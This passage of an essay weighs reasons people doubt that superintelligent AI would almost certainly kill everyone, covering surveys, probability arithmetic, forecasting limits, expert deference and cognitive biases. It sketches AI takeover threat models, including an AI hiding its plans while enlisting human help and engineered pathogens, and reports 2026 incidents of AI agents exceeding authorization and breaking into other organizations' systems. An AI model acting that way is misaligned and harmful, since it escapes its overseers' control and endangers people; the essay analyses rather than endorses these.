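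Using a chatbot is weak evidence of insincerity, too. One person's use has almost no effect on whether companies build superintelligence, so someone can fear AI and still use it to draft an email. People may also fail to act on a sincere belief for psychological reasons, so inaction doesn't prove that the 27% were only saying what sounded right.

### What an hour of argument changed at Harvard

If people reject the claim that extinction is nearly certain because they haven't heard the argument for it, hearing it from one of its authors should change their minds. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares tested something close to this at a public talk on March 11, 2026. Soares presented the case from his book for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

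About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered anonymous surveys before and after the event. The main question was ESPAI's general one, with the added assumption that AI development would be largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also said how confident they were and whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

The audience had chosen to attend the talk. Before it began, their median answer was already in the 40–60% range, and 93% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 and 70% of American voters surveyed in 2023 agreed with the same statement. Some of that difference may be due to the passage of time, but the audience's starting figure of about 50% doesn't show what the public thinks.

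After the event, the median was in the 60–80% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses the middle of each range to report a rise from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

People who knew less about the arguments before the talk were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard "a great deal", seven raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs, though two people are too few to show a trend. We would expect this pattern if the argument persuades some people the first time they hear it and has little effect after that. But the survey asked about prior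 knowledge only after the talk, and people who were surprised by the talk may have underestimated how much they already knew.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the pressure to agree with a speaker after listening to him for an hour. No one checked whether the changes lasted. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves, and Soares has an obvious interest in showing that his talk works. The results are good evidence that a talk can raise the stated estimates of some interested listeners on the same evening. They provide little evidence about people who would never have come, and none about whether the new estimates are more accurate.

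Even in this audience, near-certainty did not become the majority view. The median after the event was in the 60–80% range, so at least half of respondents still put the risk at 80% or lower.

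## Reasons that concern the argument itself

Suppose a reader gives each of the six premises for near-certainty an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the others. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For that chance to reach 95%, she would have to be about 99% sure of each premise.

The near-certainty claim assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so its proponents can more or less take for granted the first premise, that AI will go far past the human level. This helps only a little, because the remaining five premises at 80% each give a combined probability of 33%, and reaching 95% still requires about 99% for each.

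Joseph Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a well-known estimate of this kind in 2021. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he broke the argument into six claims, gave each a probability, and calculated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. The newsletter calls this a lower bound because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six claims were false. Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the number was "much too low".

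Yudkowsky objects to such calculations in general, and illustrates why with a failed election forecast. Van Gelder (2016) recounts in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2% overall, but Trump won. Yudkowsky argues that Silver should have estimated Trump's chance of passing each stage *given that he had passed the earlier ones*. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth may be well above 50%.

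The entry *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low estimate in advance may still have been reasonable, because the nomination surprised many people. It objects that anyone can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. *The multiple stage fallacy* adds that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities tend to adjust too little, because they merely imagine the earlier stages coming true.

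The same thing can happen with AI. If developers have built a superintelligence whose goals are not the ones they intended, then alignment has turned out to be hard, and their methods for detecting bad goals have probably failed too. In that case, they are less likely to correct the problem in time than it seems today.

This is a good reason to reject the 26%, but it can't justify 95% by itself. The chance that several things are all true is never higher than the chance of the least likely one. Even if the six premises were either all true or all false, giving each an 80% chance would make the overall chance only 80%. Someone who gives any necessary premise less than 95% therefore can't reach 95% for the conclusion, however strongly the premises are correlated.

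### Many steps or many routes

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which disaster requires six conditions to hold together, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can, at more than 90% "in our lifetimes". He thinks most possible futures end in ruin and that people can avoid it only by steering a narrow course.

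If there are four independent routes to disaster, each with a 30% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. This arithmetic is as easy to abuse as Silver's, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes this comparison in its title. Nine such routes give 96%, and a pessimist can easily list nine. Correlation also has the opposite effect here, because it lowers the total. If the four routes were so closely linked that either all of them happened or none did, the total would be 30%.

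Some premises of the argument could indeed be true in many ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages that an AI scientist or engineer could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and says that many of them would be enough on their own for it to outperform us quickly. Refuting one of these advantages therefore does little to weaken that premise. But having many ways to be true makes only that premise more secure, not the others. Even if a superintelligence had a thousand ways to kill everyone, a 20% chance that its goals would lead it to leave people alive would mean that its chance of killing everyone was at most 80%.

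One can test whether the argument needs a premise by supposing that the premise is false and asking whether people would probably die anyway. Developers who get a second try at alignment might fail again, so the premise that they get only one try strengthens the argument but isn't essential. The argument fails if the superintelligence has goals that include human welfare, or if people can reliably stop it. The case for near-certainty therefore depends mostly on a series of premises that must all be true, though some of them could be true in more than one way.

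In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of safety that could let humanity survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI's goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail, so the probability of that is found by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

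The near-certainty claim assumes that the barriers and the ban have already failed, so the last column below multiplies only the chances for alignment and oversight.

| Chance that each layer fails | All four layers fail | Alignment and oversight both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% ("strong optimist") | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50% ("moderate optimist") | 6.25% | 25% |
| 90% ("pessimist") | 66% | 81% |

Even the pessimist's estimate falls short of near-certainty. To reach 90%, she would have to give alignment and oversight each about a 95% chance of failing. The model's outcome is also broader than extinction, since Cappelen and colleagues define destruction to include a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy over the next few thousand years.

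Cappelen and colleagues' framework is just as awkward for people who dismiss the danger. Someone who sees at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge, and wants to keep their estimate of the overall risk below 5%, must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. Cappelen and colleagues think sceptics should have to explain how humanity would survive, not only criticise extinction scenarios.

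### The physical difficulty of killing everyone

To cause human extinction, a hostile superintelligence would have to kill eight billion people, including those on remote islands. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI could do this, setting aside whether it would want to. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

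Some people who reject the claim don't think nuclear weapons would be enough to kill everyone. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all its farmland, and even the best-placed explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Civilization might collapse, but some people would probably survive.

A pandemic is more plausible, although a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician quoted in Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, doubts that any pathogen would kill everyone, because some people's immune systems would resist it. Vermeer's team thinks someone could probably design a *combination* of pathogens that killed nearly 100% of people. Reaching communities that isolated themselves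 would be harder.

The third threat they considered was climate change. People could survive a great deal of ordinary warming by moving, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team found two routes to extinction that it couldn't rule out, though both would be "immensely challenging". It concluded that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

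*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that the main obstacle to AI causing human extinction is its dependence on people to mine metals, run power stations, make chips and lay cables. They expect a superintelligence to notice that it depends on us, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, and to keep us alive. Before AI could do without people, someone would have to automate the entire supply chain, and people could intervene at every major step.

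They also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction, though many of the victims were presumably more intelligent than plants. The example shows that a species can cause extinctions without being intelligent. But it also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account, because the plants had no hostile intentions and killed by changing the environment that other species needed.

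Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a list of methods includes only those its compilers could think of, and that a superintelligence could use others, just as Stockfish can win with a plan its opponent didn't foresee. This is a fair criticism of any list, but it doesn't show that a workable method exists. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas a superintelligence would start with whatever people had let it control and might have to win from there.

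The obstacles would matter much less if the AI had plenty of time. Isolated survivors are a problem for an AI that has to finish before people can fight back. If it had already taken permanent control of the world's industry, it could search for survivors for centuries, or cover the land they need with power plants. It would also need human workers only until it had machines to replace them. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence with a fully automated economy might decide to kill us.

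The physical difficulty is therefore a good argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against extinction after a loss of control. It also gives people time to notice what is happening. The value of the checkpoints would depend on whether the AI looked dangerous when people reached them, since few would object to automating a mine if every system involved seemed obedient.

### Earlier predictions of the end

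People have often predicted the end of the world and have so far always been wrong. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot places warnings about AI in this tradition and calls the predicted apocalypse "no different than the ones of yesteryears". On this view, the warnings are better read as an expression of old anxieties than as a guide to policy.

A rule of thumb that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace quantifies this objection. If something has failed to happen in *n* similar trials, the rule gives it a chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) on the next one. Under this rule, after a hundred failed predictions, the next has about a 1% chance of coming true.

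The usual reply is that if any prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Anyone who looks at the record will therefore find only failed predictions, whether the dangers were imaginary or humanity was extremely lucky.

This reply goes too far if it means that we can learn nothing from our survival. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could never have observed his own death, but he would still have good reason to suspect that they had missed on purpose. In the same way, our survival is some evidence that past dangers were small, though philosophers disagree about how much. Survivors can also check predictions of lesser disasters. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not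 occur.

But Laplace's rule applies only to similar trials. Most failed predictions of the end of the world were based on scripture, comets or calendars, so their failure is weak evidence about what would happen if companies built a machine more capable than everyone trying to control it.

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They rejected the idea because they calculated how fast the burning air would lose energy and found that the fire couldn't sustain itself, not because earlier predictions of doom had failed. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. The long record of failed predictions is a reason to demand good evidence from anyone who predicts the end of the world, but it doesn't remove the need to examine that evidence.

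### Probabilities without a basis

Scribner notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should therefore ignore the estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

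One way to estimate the probability of an event is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of a species building superintelligence. Another way is to use a theory. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and how the frequency falls with size. No comparable theory covers technical progress and how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, which a sceptic might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

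Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could be good enough. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, but the other never gives an answer below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Even an error this large would barely affect her overall score, because such events almost never happen. Telling the two forecasters apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

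This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the difference between estimates of 1% and one in a million. It matters less for the difference between 10% and 95%, because a forecaster who regularly confused those would soon make obvious errors on ordinary questions. The stronger objection to high estimates is that there are no past cases or theory to base them on.

That objection also counts against very low figures. Someone who starts from even odds needs strong evidence to reach either 95%, which means odds of 19 to 1 that the disaster happens, or 0.1%, which means odds of 999 to 1 that it doesn't. Starting from much lower odds because most disasters that people imagine never happen assumes that superintelligence belongs with those other disasters, which is the kind of comparison Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

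The two list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, including that people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimates, but don't discuss them. They explain that people use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who give them. That is a reasonable rule for governments, as the presumption of innocence is for courts. But a government that declines to restrict AI for lack of evidence hasn't shown that AI is safe, just as an acquittal for lack of evidence doesn't show that the defendant is innocent.

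Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He thought the uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that a sensible policy should also do well if the danger is high.

AI Impacts' more basic reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on some estimate of its benefits and harms, even if no one writes it down. AI Impacts thinks that when no trustworthy model exists, the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

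Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. Such policies have much to recommend them, but no policy on whether to allow superintelligence suits both a 0.1% and a 95% risk of extinction. A rough estimate can still help with that decision, since it only has to fall on one side of a threshold. A voter who would support a ban at any risk above 2% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10% or 50%. She does need some reason to think it is above 2%, and an argument too weak to justify 95% could still give her one.

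### How much the evidence shows so far

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies heavily on parables and invented scenarios. Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, calls the book's arguments "often speculative", but adds that Yudkowsky and Soares have little choice because they are writing about something that may never exist or may work in ways nobody can foresee.

In the paper *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) uses the record of 2023 to 2025 to test the argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. He describes the book as predicting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, which omits the condition that someone builds it. That condition was not met in those years, so the record cannot show what a superintelligence would do.

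Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, made a more recent case against the argument in October 2026, after OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI. In Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he accepts that many of the results are correct and expects machines to outperform people at more and more tasks, but he denies that any of this shows AI can keep improving itself without human direction.

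Klainerman considers the best examples of self-improvement he can find. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own software, tests the changes, and can become better at making further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. He thinks these systems "do not come close" to a self-sustaining rise in general intelligence, because people still set their goals and decide how to measure success.

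Klainerman compares building self-improving AI to creating life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years of work, biologists can make many of a cell's components but not a cell, because the components have to keep one another going, and reactions that work separately can interfere when combined. He expects self-improving AI to face a similar difficulty. He also doubts that training toward a fixed objective can produce new concepts, and asks what loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) would have led to the discovery of calculus or the theory of evolution. He regards predictions that AGI will soon kill us all as irresponsible, and wants people to distinguish real concerns about present uses of AI from "sweeping predictions presented with unwarranted certainty".

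Klainerman argues convincingly that nobody has demonstrated runaway self-improvement. The comparison with the origin of life is less convincing, since it shows only that one hard problem has gone unsolved for a long time. AI developers also already have systems that do useful research, while chemists trying to assemble a first cell have no working version to improve on. Superintelligence might not even require AI to improve itself independently, if people keep making the important discoveries with AI's help.

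More importantly, most of Klainerman's argument is about whether and when superintelligence will exist. Someone could agree with all of it and still believe that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built. He proposes building powerful tools and giving up the ambition to make AI that surpasses people at everything. That is not so far from MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence, though he fears a movement to halt AI research.

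In 2026, AI companies also disclosed several incidents in which their agents took unauthorized actions, including breaking into other organizations' computer systems. The agents kept pursuing their tasks past barriers that should have stopped them, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable systems to do. The incidents showed that developers don't fully control what their systems do, and they make it harder to dismiss the whole argument as speculation.

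The incidents don't prove the most extreme parts of the argument. The agents weren't trying to kill anyone, and they were far from powerful enough to defeat humanity. People discovered what the agents had done and could respond. This is some evidence against the idea that humanity won't get a second chance after the first serious failure, because developers can learn from failures they survive. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from weak systems may not apply to a much stronger one.

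Suppose someone puts the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Incidents of AI agents disobeying would justify raising her estimate to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, only if they were 171 times as likely if superintelligence is lethal as they would be if it isn't. That seems implausible, because careless training and poor security would produce disobedient agents in either case. If the incidents are twice as likely in the lethal case, her estimate should rise to 18%. If they are five times as likely, it should rise to 36%. These increases are large, but they would leave her far from near-certain.

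### How far to defer to experts

People with no special knowledge of AI might defer to the experts, few of whom are nearly certain of extinction. Ethics Unwrapped hesitates to judge the question at all, because so many highly qualified people disagree. But anyone who votes on AI policy or advises a child on a career still has to act on some guess about the risk.

It is also unclear which experts to follow. An engineer's opinion of a bridge is valuable because engineers have seen many bridges stand and some collapse, but AI researchers have never seen a superintelligence. Their training is most relevant to whether AI can go far past the human level and whether developers can choose its goals, and much less relevant to whether a superintelligence would need the land people live on or who would win a conflict with it. Many researchers also haven't studied the argument closely, as Field found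 when he asked them about instrumental convergence.

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier findings that subject experts predict less accurately than people trained in forecasting. They say anyone who wants a number should prefer the forecasters' estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate was much lower than the experts', but superforecasters have no track record on this kind of question either.

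Relying on individual experts is worse than relying on a large survey, because readers can find an expert for almost any figure and pick the one they like. Klainerman notes that Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Researchers' expertise does make their disagreement informative. An argument strong enough to justify 95% would probably persuade a large share of the people best able to judge its technical premises, at least among those who had studied it. Yet even the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, who mostly expect very capable AI soon, gave a median of 25%.

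Suppose a layperson reads the book and comes away 95% convinced, then learns that the median researcher's estimate is 10%. One simple way to combine the figures is a weighted average. If she trusts her own judgment as much as the researchers', she should end up at about 53%. To stay above 90%, she would have to give her own judgment more than 94% of the weight. The figures aren't quite comparable, because hers is conditional on someone building superintelligence and theirs isn't, but correcting for this would have to raise the researchers' figure enormously to justify near-certainty.

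The same averaging applies to people who think the danger is negligible. Someone who starts at 0.1% and gives the researchers equal weight should end up at about 5%.

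## Reasons that lie in how people judge unprecedented disasters

People may also doubt a danger because of how the human mind handles risk, however good the argument for it is. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006; published in a 2008 book) reviewed the psychological experiments that seemed relevant. Hardly any of them concerned extinction, and Yudkowsky noted that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed. Psychologists have since run some experiments on extinction, and a few on AI.

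Some of this research measures how likely people think a disaster is, and some measures how much they care about preventing it. The results about caring can explain why someone who accepts the danger does little about it, but not why someone else doubts the danger.

### No disaster to remember

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, although disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated closely with what two newspapers reported (0.85 and 0.89).

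Yudkowsky was more concerned with events that have no examples. People who live on flood plains often refuse insurance even at heavily subsidized prices. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that they prepare only for losses as large as those from the floods they remember. Nobody remembers an extinction, so people may underestimate its probability.

People's estimates of extinction risk are not especially low, though. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans for the chance of human extinction within 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. Among 143 people in China, it was 15%. In both countries, about three-quarters gave at least 1%. These figures cover every cause of extinction, and asking for a percentage may have raised them. Still, the American median is close to the 6% that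 experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, so the lack of a precedent doesn't seem to make extinction unthinkable.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides a direct test on AI. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and a control group saw none. If a shortage of examples holds belief down, the headlines should raise it. Among 3,000 Americans in February 2024, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A repeat with 4,800 people found a rise of 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The headlines therefore had a small effect, though reading a headline is a poor substitute for remembering a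 disaster.

Real incidents might have more influence, but they could reassure people rather than alarm them. Yudkowsky argues that people who have lived through small hazards treat them as an upper limit on how bad things can get. Someone who watched AI companies contain their misbehaving agents in 2026 could conclude that AI accidents are a nuisance that engineers know how to handle.

### Eight billion deaths

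Scope insensitivity means that people's concern barely grows with the size of the harm. In a 1993 experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The same thing happens with human deaths. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, people would pay only four times as much when the risk was 600 times as large.

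In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) examined whether people see extinction as worse in kind than other catastrophes. They asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. In the control group, 213 people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Only 23% of them thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second.

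Schubert and colleagues gave other groups altered versions of the question. When people were reminded that survivors could go on to a long future, 50% chose the step to extinction, and 77% did when that future was also free of war and sadness. When the victims were zebras, 44% did, presumably because people felt less for the individual animals and thought more about the species. Among people already devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 out of 28 did so without any prompting.

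The majority's answer is consistent with the arithmetic, because going from no deaths to 80% of people dying kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%. Extinction is uniquely bad only if the loss of future generations matters a great deal, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Someone can also believe that extinction would be the worst possible outcome and that it won't happen, and nobody in this study gave a probability.

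Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to deserve the highest priority. The median American answer was 30%, and 71% of participants set their threshold above their own estimate of the risk. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, half first set a threshold for a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Thinking about scale in this way reduced their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But if only the number of deaths mattered, the threshold for eight billion people would be 8,000 times lower than for one million. The exercise also did not change how participants ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other current problems.

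Scope insensitivity may therefore help explain why most voters who expect AI to cause extinction rank other issues higher, but it gives them no reason to doubt that AI will cause it.

### Expecting things to turn out well

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than experience warrants. In 1994, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students to forecast when they would finish their theses, both realistically and if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than their realistic forecast and 7 days longer than their worst-case forecast.

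It is unclear whether this bias makes people overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI. Developers who underestimate difficulties will expect to solve alignment too soon, which makes the danger greater than they think, but they will also expect superintelligence too soon, which makes the danger less urgent than they think. Yudkowsky admits that he once expected AI too soon. He gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2005 and 2025, but by 2006 he considered that statement "complete gibberish".

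Optimism about one's own luck compared with other people's is different, and it can't explain disbelief in extinction, because extinction would kill everyone. Neil Weinstein found this kind of optimism in 1980 among students, who thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes such as an early heart attack.

Liking a technology may lead people to underestimate its risks. In experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in 2000, information that made a technology such as nuclear power seem more beneficial also made it seem less risky, even though the information didn't cover risk. Psychologists call this tendency to judge by an overall good or bad feeling the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected the largest benefits from AI and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. People who find chatbots useful could also underestimate the risk from AI, while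 people who dislike AI companies could overestimate it.

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual despite a threat. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke began to enter a room where people were sitting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people were in the room together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, somebody would have done so 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Many of those who didn't report the smoke had decided that it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

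The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, applies this idea to AI. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* repeats a claim that about 80% of people show signs of normalcy bias in disasters, and says that survivors of the September 11 attacks waited an average of six minutes before leaving the towers. They hesitated even with smoke or an explosion in front of them, while someone who reads about superintelligence has only an argument to go on.

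Assuming that life will go on as usual is correct most of the time. It becomes a bias when people hold the assumption despite good evidence against it, and the two sides disagree about how good that evidence is in the case of AI.

### Keeping death out of mind

Terror management theory is a general account of how people deal with knowing that they will die. According to the theory, they first push thoughts of death away and later, when that fails, cling more tightly to their culture and self-esteem.

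In the standard experiment, participants write about either their own death or a neutral topic, such as watching television. After a few minutes of distraction, they rate an essay that criticizes their country. Those who wrote about death are expected to judge its author more harshly. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe a review of 277 such experiments that found an average correlation of 0.35, but a later review put it at about 0.17. The later review also found that the effect on essay ratings was not robust after it corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results. Treger and colleagues ran five studies of their own and could not reproduce the basic effect in any of them.

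These failures count against the idea that reminders of death make people defend their culture. They are weaker evidence on whether people push away the thought of death, which is what matters for disbelief in AI risk. Rating an essay about America is also very different from judging a forecast about AI.

### Disbelief as a flinch

Campaigners often describe people pushing the idea away like this. PauseAI says that most people first respond to the subject with "ridicule, denial and disbelief" and that fear often comes only after long thought. It attributes this to several of the biases above and to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A person who expects to grow old, and her children to do the same, will look for some explanation of scientists' warnings other than that they are right.

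A writer using the pseudonym A. Nobody goes further in a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claiming that 99.9% of people will never be able to accept that AI will cause extinction. The writer lists typical replies, such as "There are too many unknowns" and "Humanity has always survived existential threats before", and classes them all as defence mechanisms.

Both accounts honestly describe what it is like to raise the subject and get a joke or a shrug in return, but neither writer measured anything. Both also assume that the danger is real, so they treat disbelief as a symptom to explain. A. Nobody interprets a joke, "Yeah, I read it" and an objection all as avoidance, which means no reply could count as reasoned doubt. Yet "There are too many unknowns" is a short version of what Narayanan and Kapoor argue at length, and whether they are right doesn't depend on how they feel about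 dying. PauseAI is more generous. It accepts that people who remember failed doomsday predictions have an understandable point and may not have seen the same information, an explanation that doesn't assume they are avoiding the subject.

The strongest version of the claim is also hard to reconcile with the evidence. In a September 2026 poll, 17% of Americans said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, far more than one in a thousand. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk provides a more direct test. If people become afraid only after long thought, newcomers to the subject should have given lower estimates of the risk before the talk than people who knew it well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant relation between familiarity and these initial estimates. If newcomers had flinched from the idea, they would have lowered their estimates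 after the talk, but most raised them. They also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

However, people who recoil from the subject would probably not attend such a talk. Of the 129 people who filled in the first questionnaire, 40 could not be matched to a second one, and the study would miss anyone who recoiled and left. The results show that some newcomers can take in the argument without recoiling, but not that few people recoil.

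### Unwelcome remedies

Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes the remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay demonstrated it in 2014 by showing people a scientific statement about rising temperatures, together with a policy to address climate change. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the statement when the policy was government regulation, and 55% agreed when it was free-market technology. Democrats' agreement hardly depended on the policy. In another of the pair's studies, liberals showed the same effect, playing down violent burglary when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

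Yudkowsky describes the general mechanism with a distinction from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. People ask whether the evidence *compels* them to believe a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it *allows* them to believe one they like.

MIRI's remedy, a worldwide ban on superintelligence, is very unwelcome to people who distrust governments or hope that AI will cure diseases. If solution aversion were a major cause of disbelief, we would expect fewer believers on the American right, where distrust of regulation is more common. The September 2026 poll found no difference between right and left in the share who were almost certain of extinction. This is only weak evidence against solution aversion, because neither party had settled on a position on AI and many respondents may never have heard of the proposed ban. Researchers could easily repeat Campbell and Kay's experiment with AI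 by giving all participants the same warning, but proposing a global ban to half of them and a new safety technology to the rest.

People might also doubt a problem because they see no remedy, but Coleman and colleagues found little sign of such hopelessness about extinction in general. Of their American respondents, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. When asked who could make a meaningful difference, another sample gave governments an average of 5.8 out of 7 and ordinary citizens 3.0. The low rating for citizens is a reason for an individual to stop thinking about the subject, but not to conclude that the danger is unreal.

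### Too much like a film

Some people dismiss the claim because it sounds like science fiction. Yudkowsky thinks the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of myths and films, and they no longer feel that a prediction requires expertise. He admits that this is only his own observation.

The resemblance to fiction is a poor reason for disbelief. Novelists have also described asteroids that destroy civilization, and Yudkowsky points out that we have to study astronomy, not literary criticism, to learn how often asteroids hit the Earth. The case that he and Soares make doesn't depend on any film. Anyone whose only reason to fear AI was a film should discount that fear heavily, because writers invent many disasters for excitement and few of them ever happen.

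It is also unclear how much people discount fiction. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave readers a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall, and told some that it was true and others that it was invented. The story influenced both groups' beliefs to a similar degree. A murder in a mall is much easier to imagine than a hostile superintelligence, so people might treat a story about AI differently.

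Both sides blame films for the other side's opinion. PauseAI thinks that stories have taught people to expect a hero, a foolish mistake by the machine and a happy ending. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people use about AI risk, records two speakers who say that fiction has conditioned the public to fear AI. Yudkowsky himself complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. A film in which machines nearly exterminate humanity and then lose could easily teach viewers both to fear AI and to expect humans to win.

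### Biases towards belief

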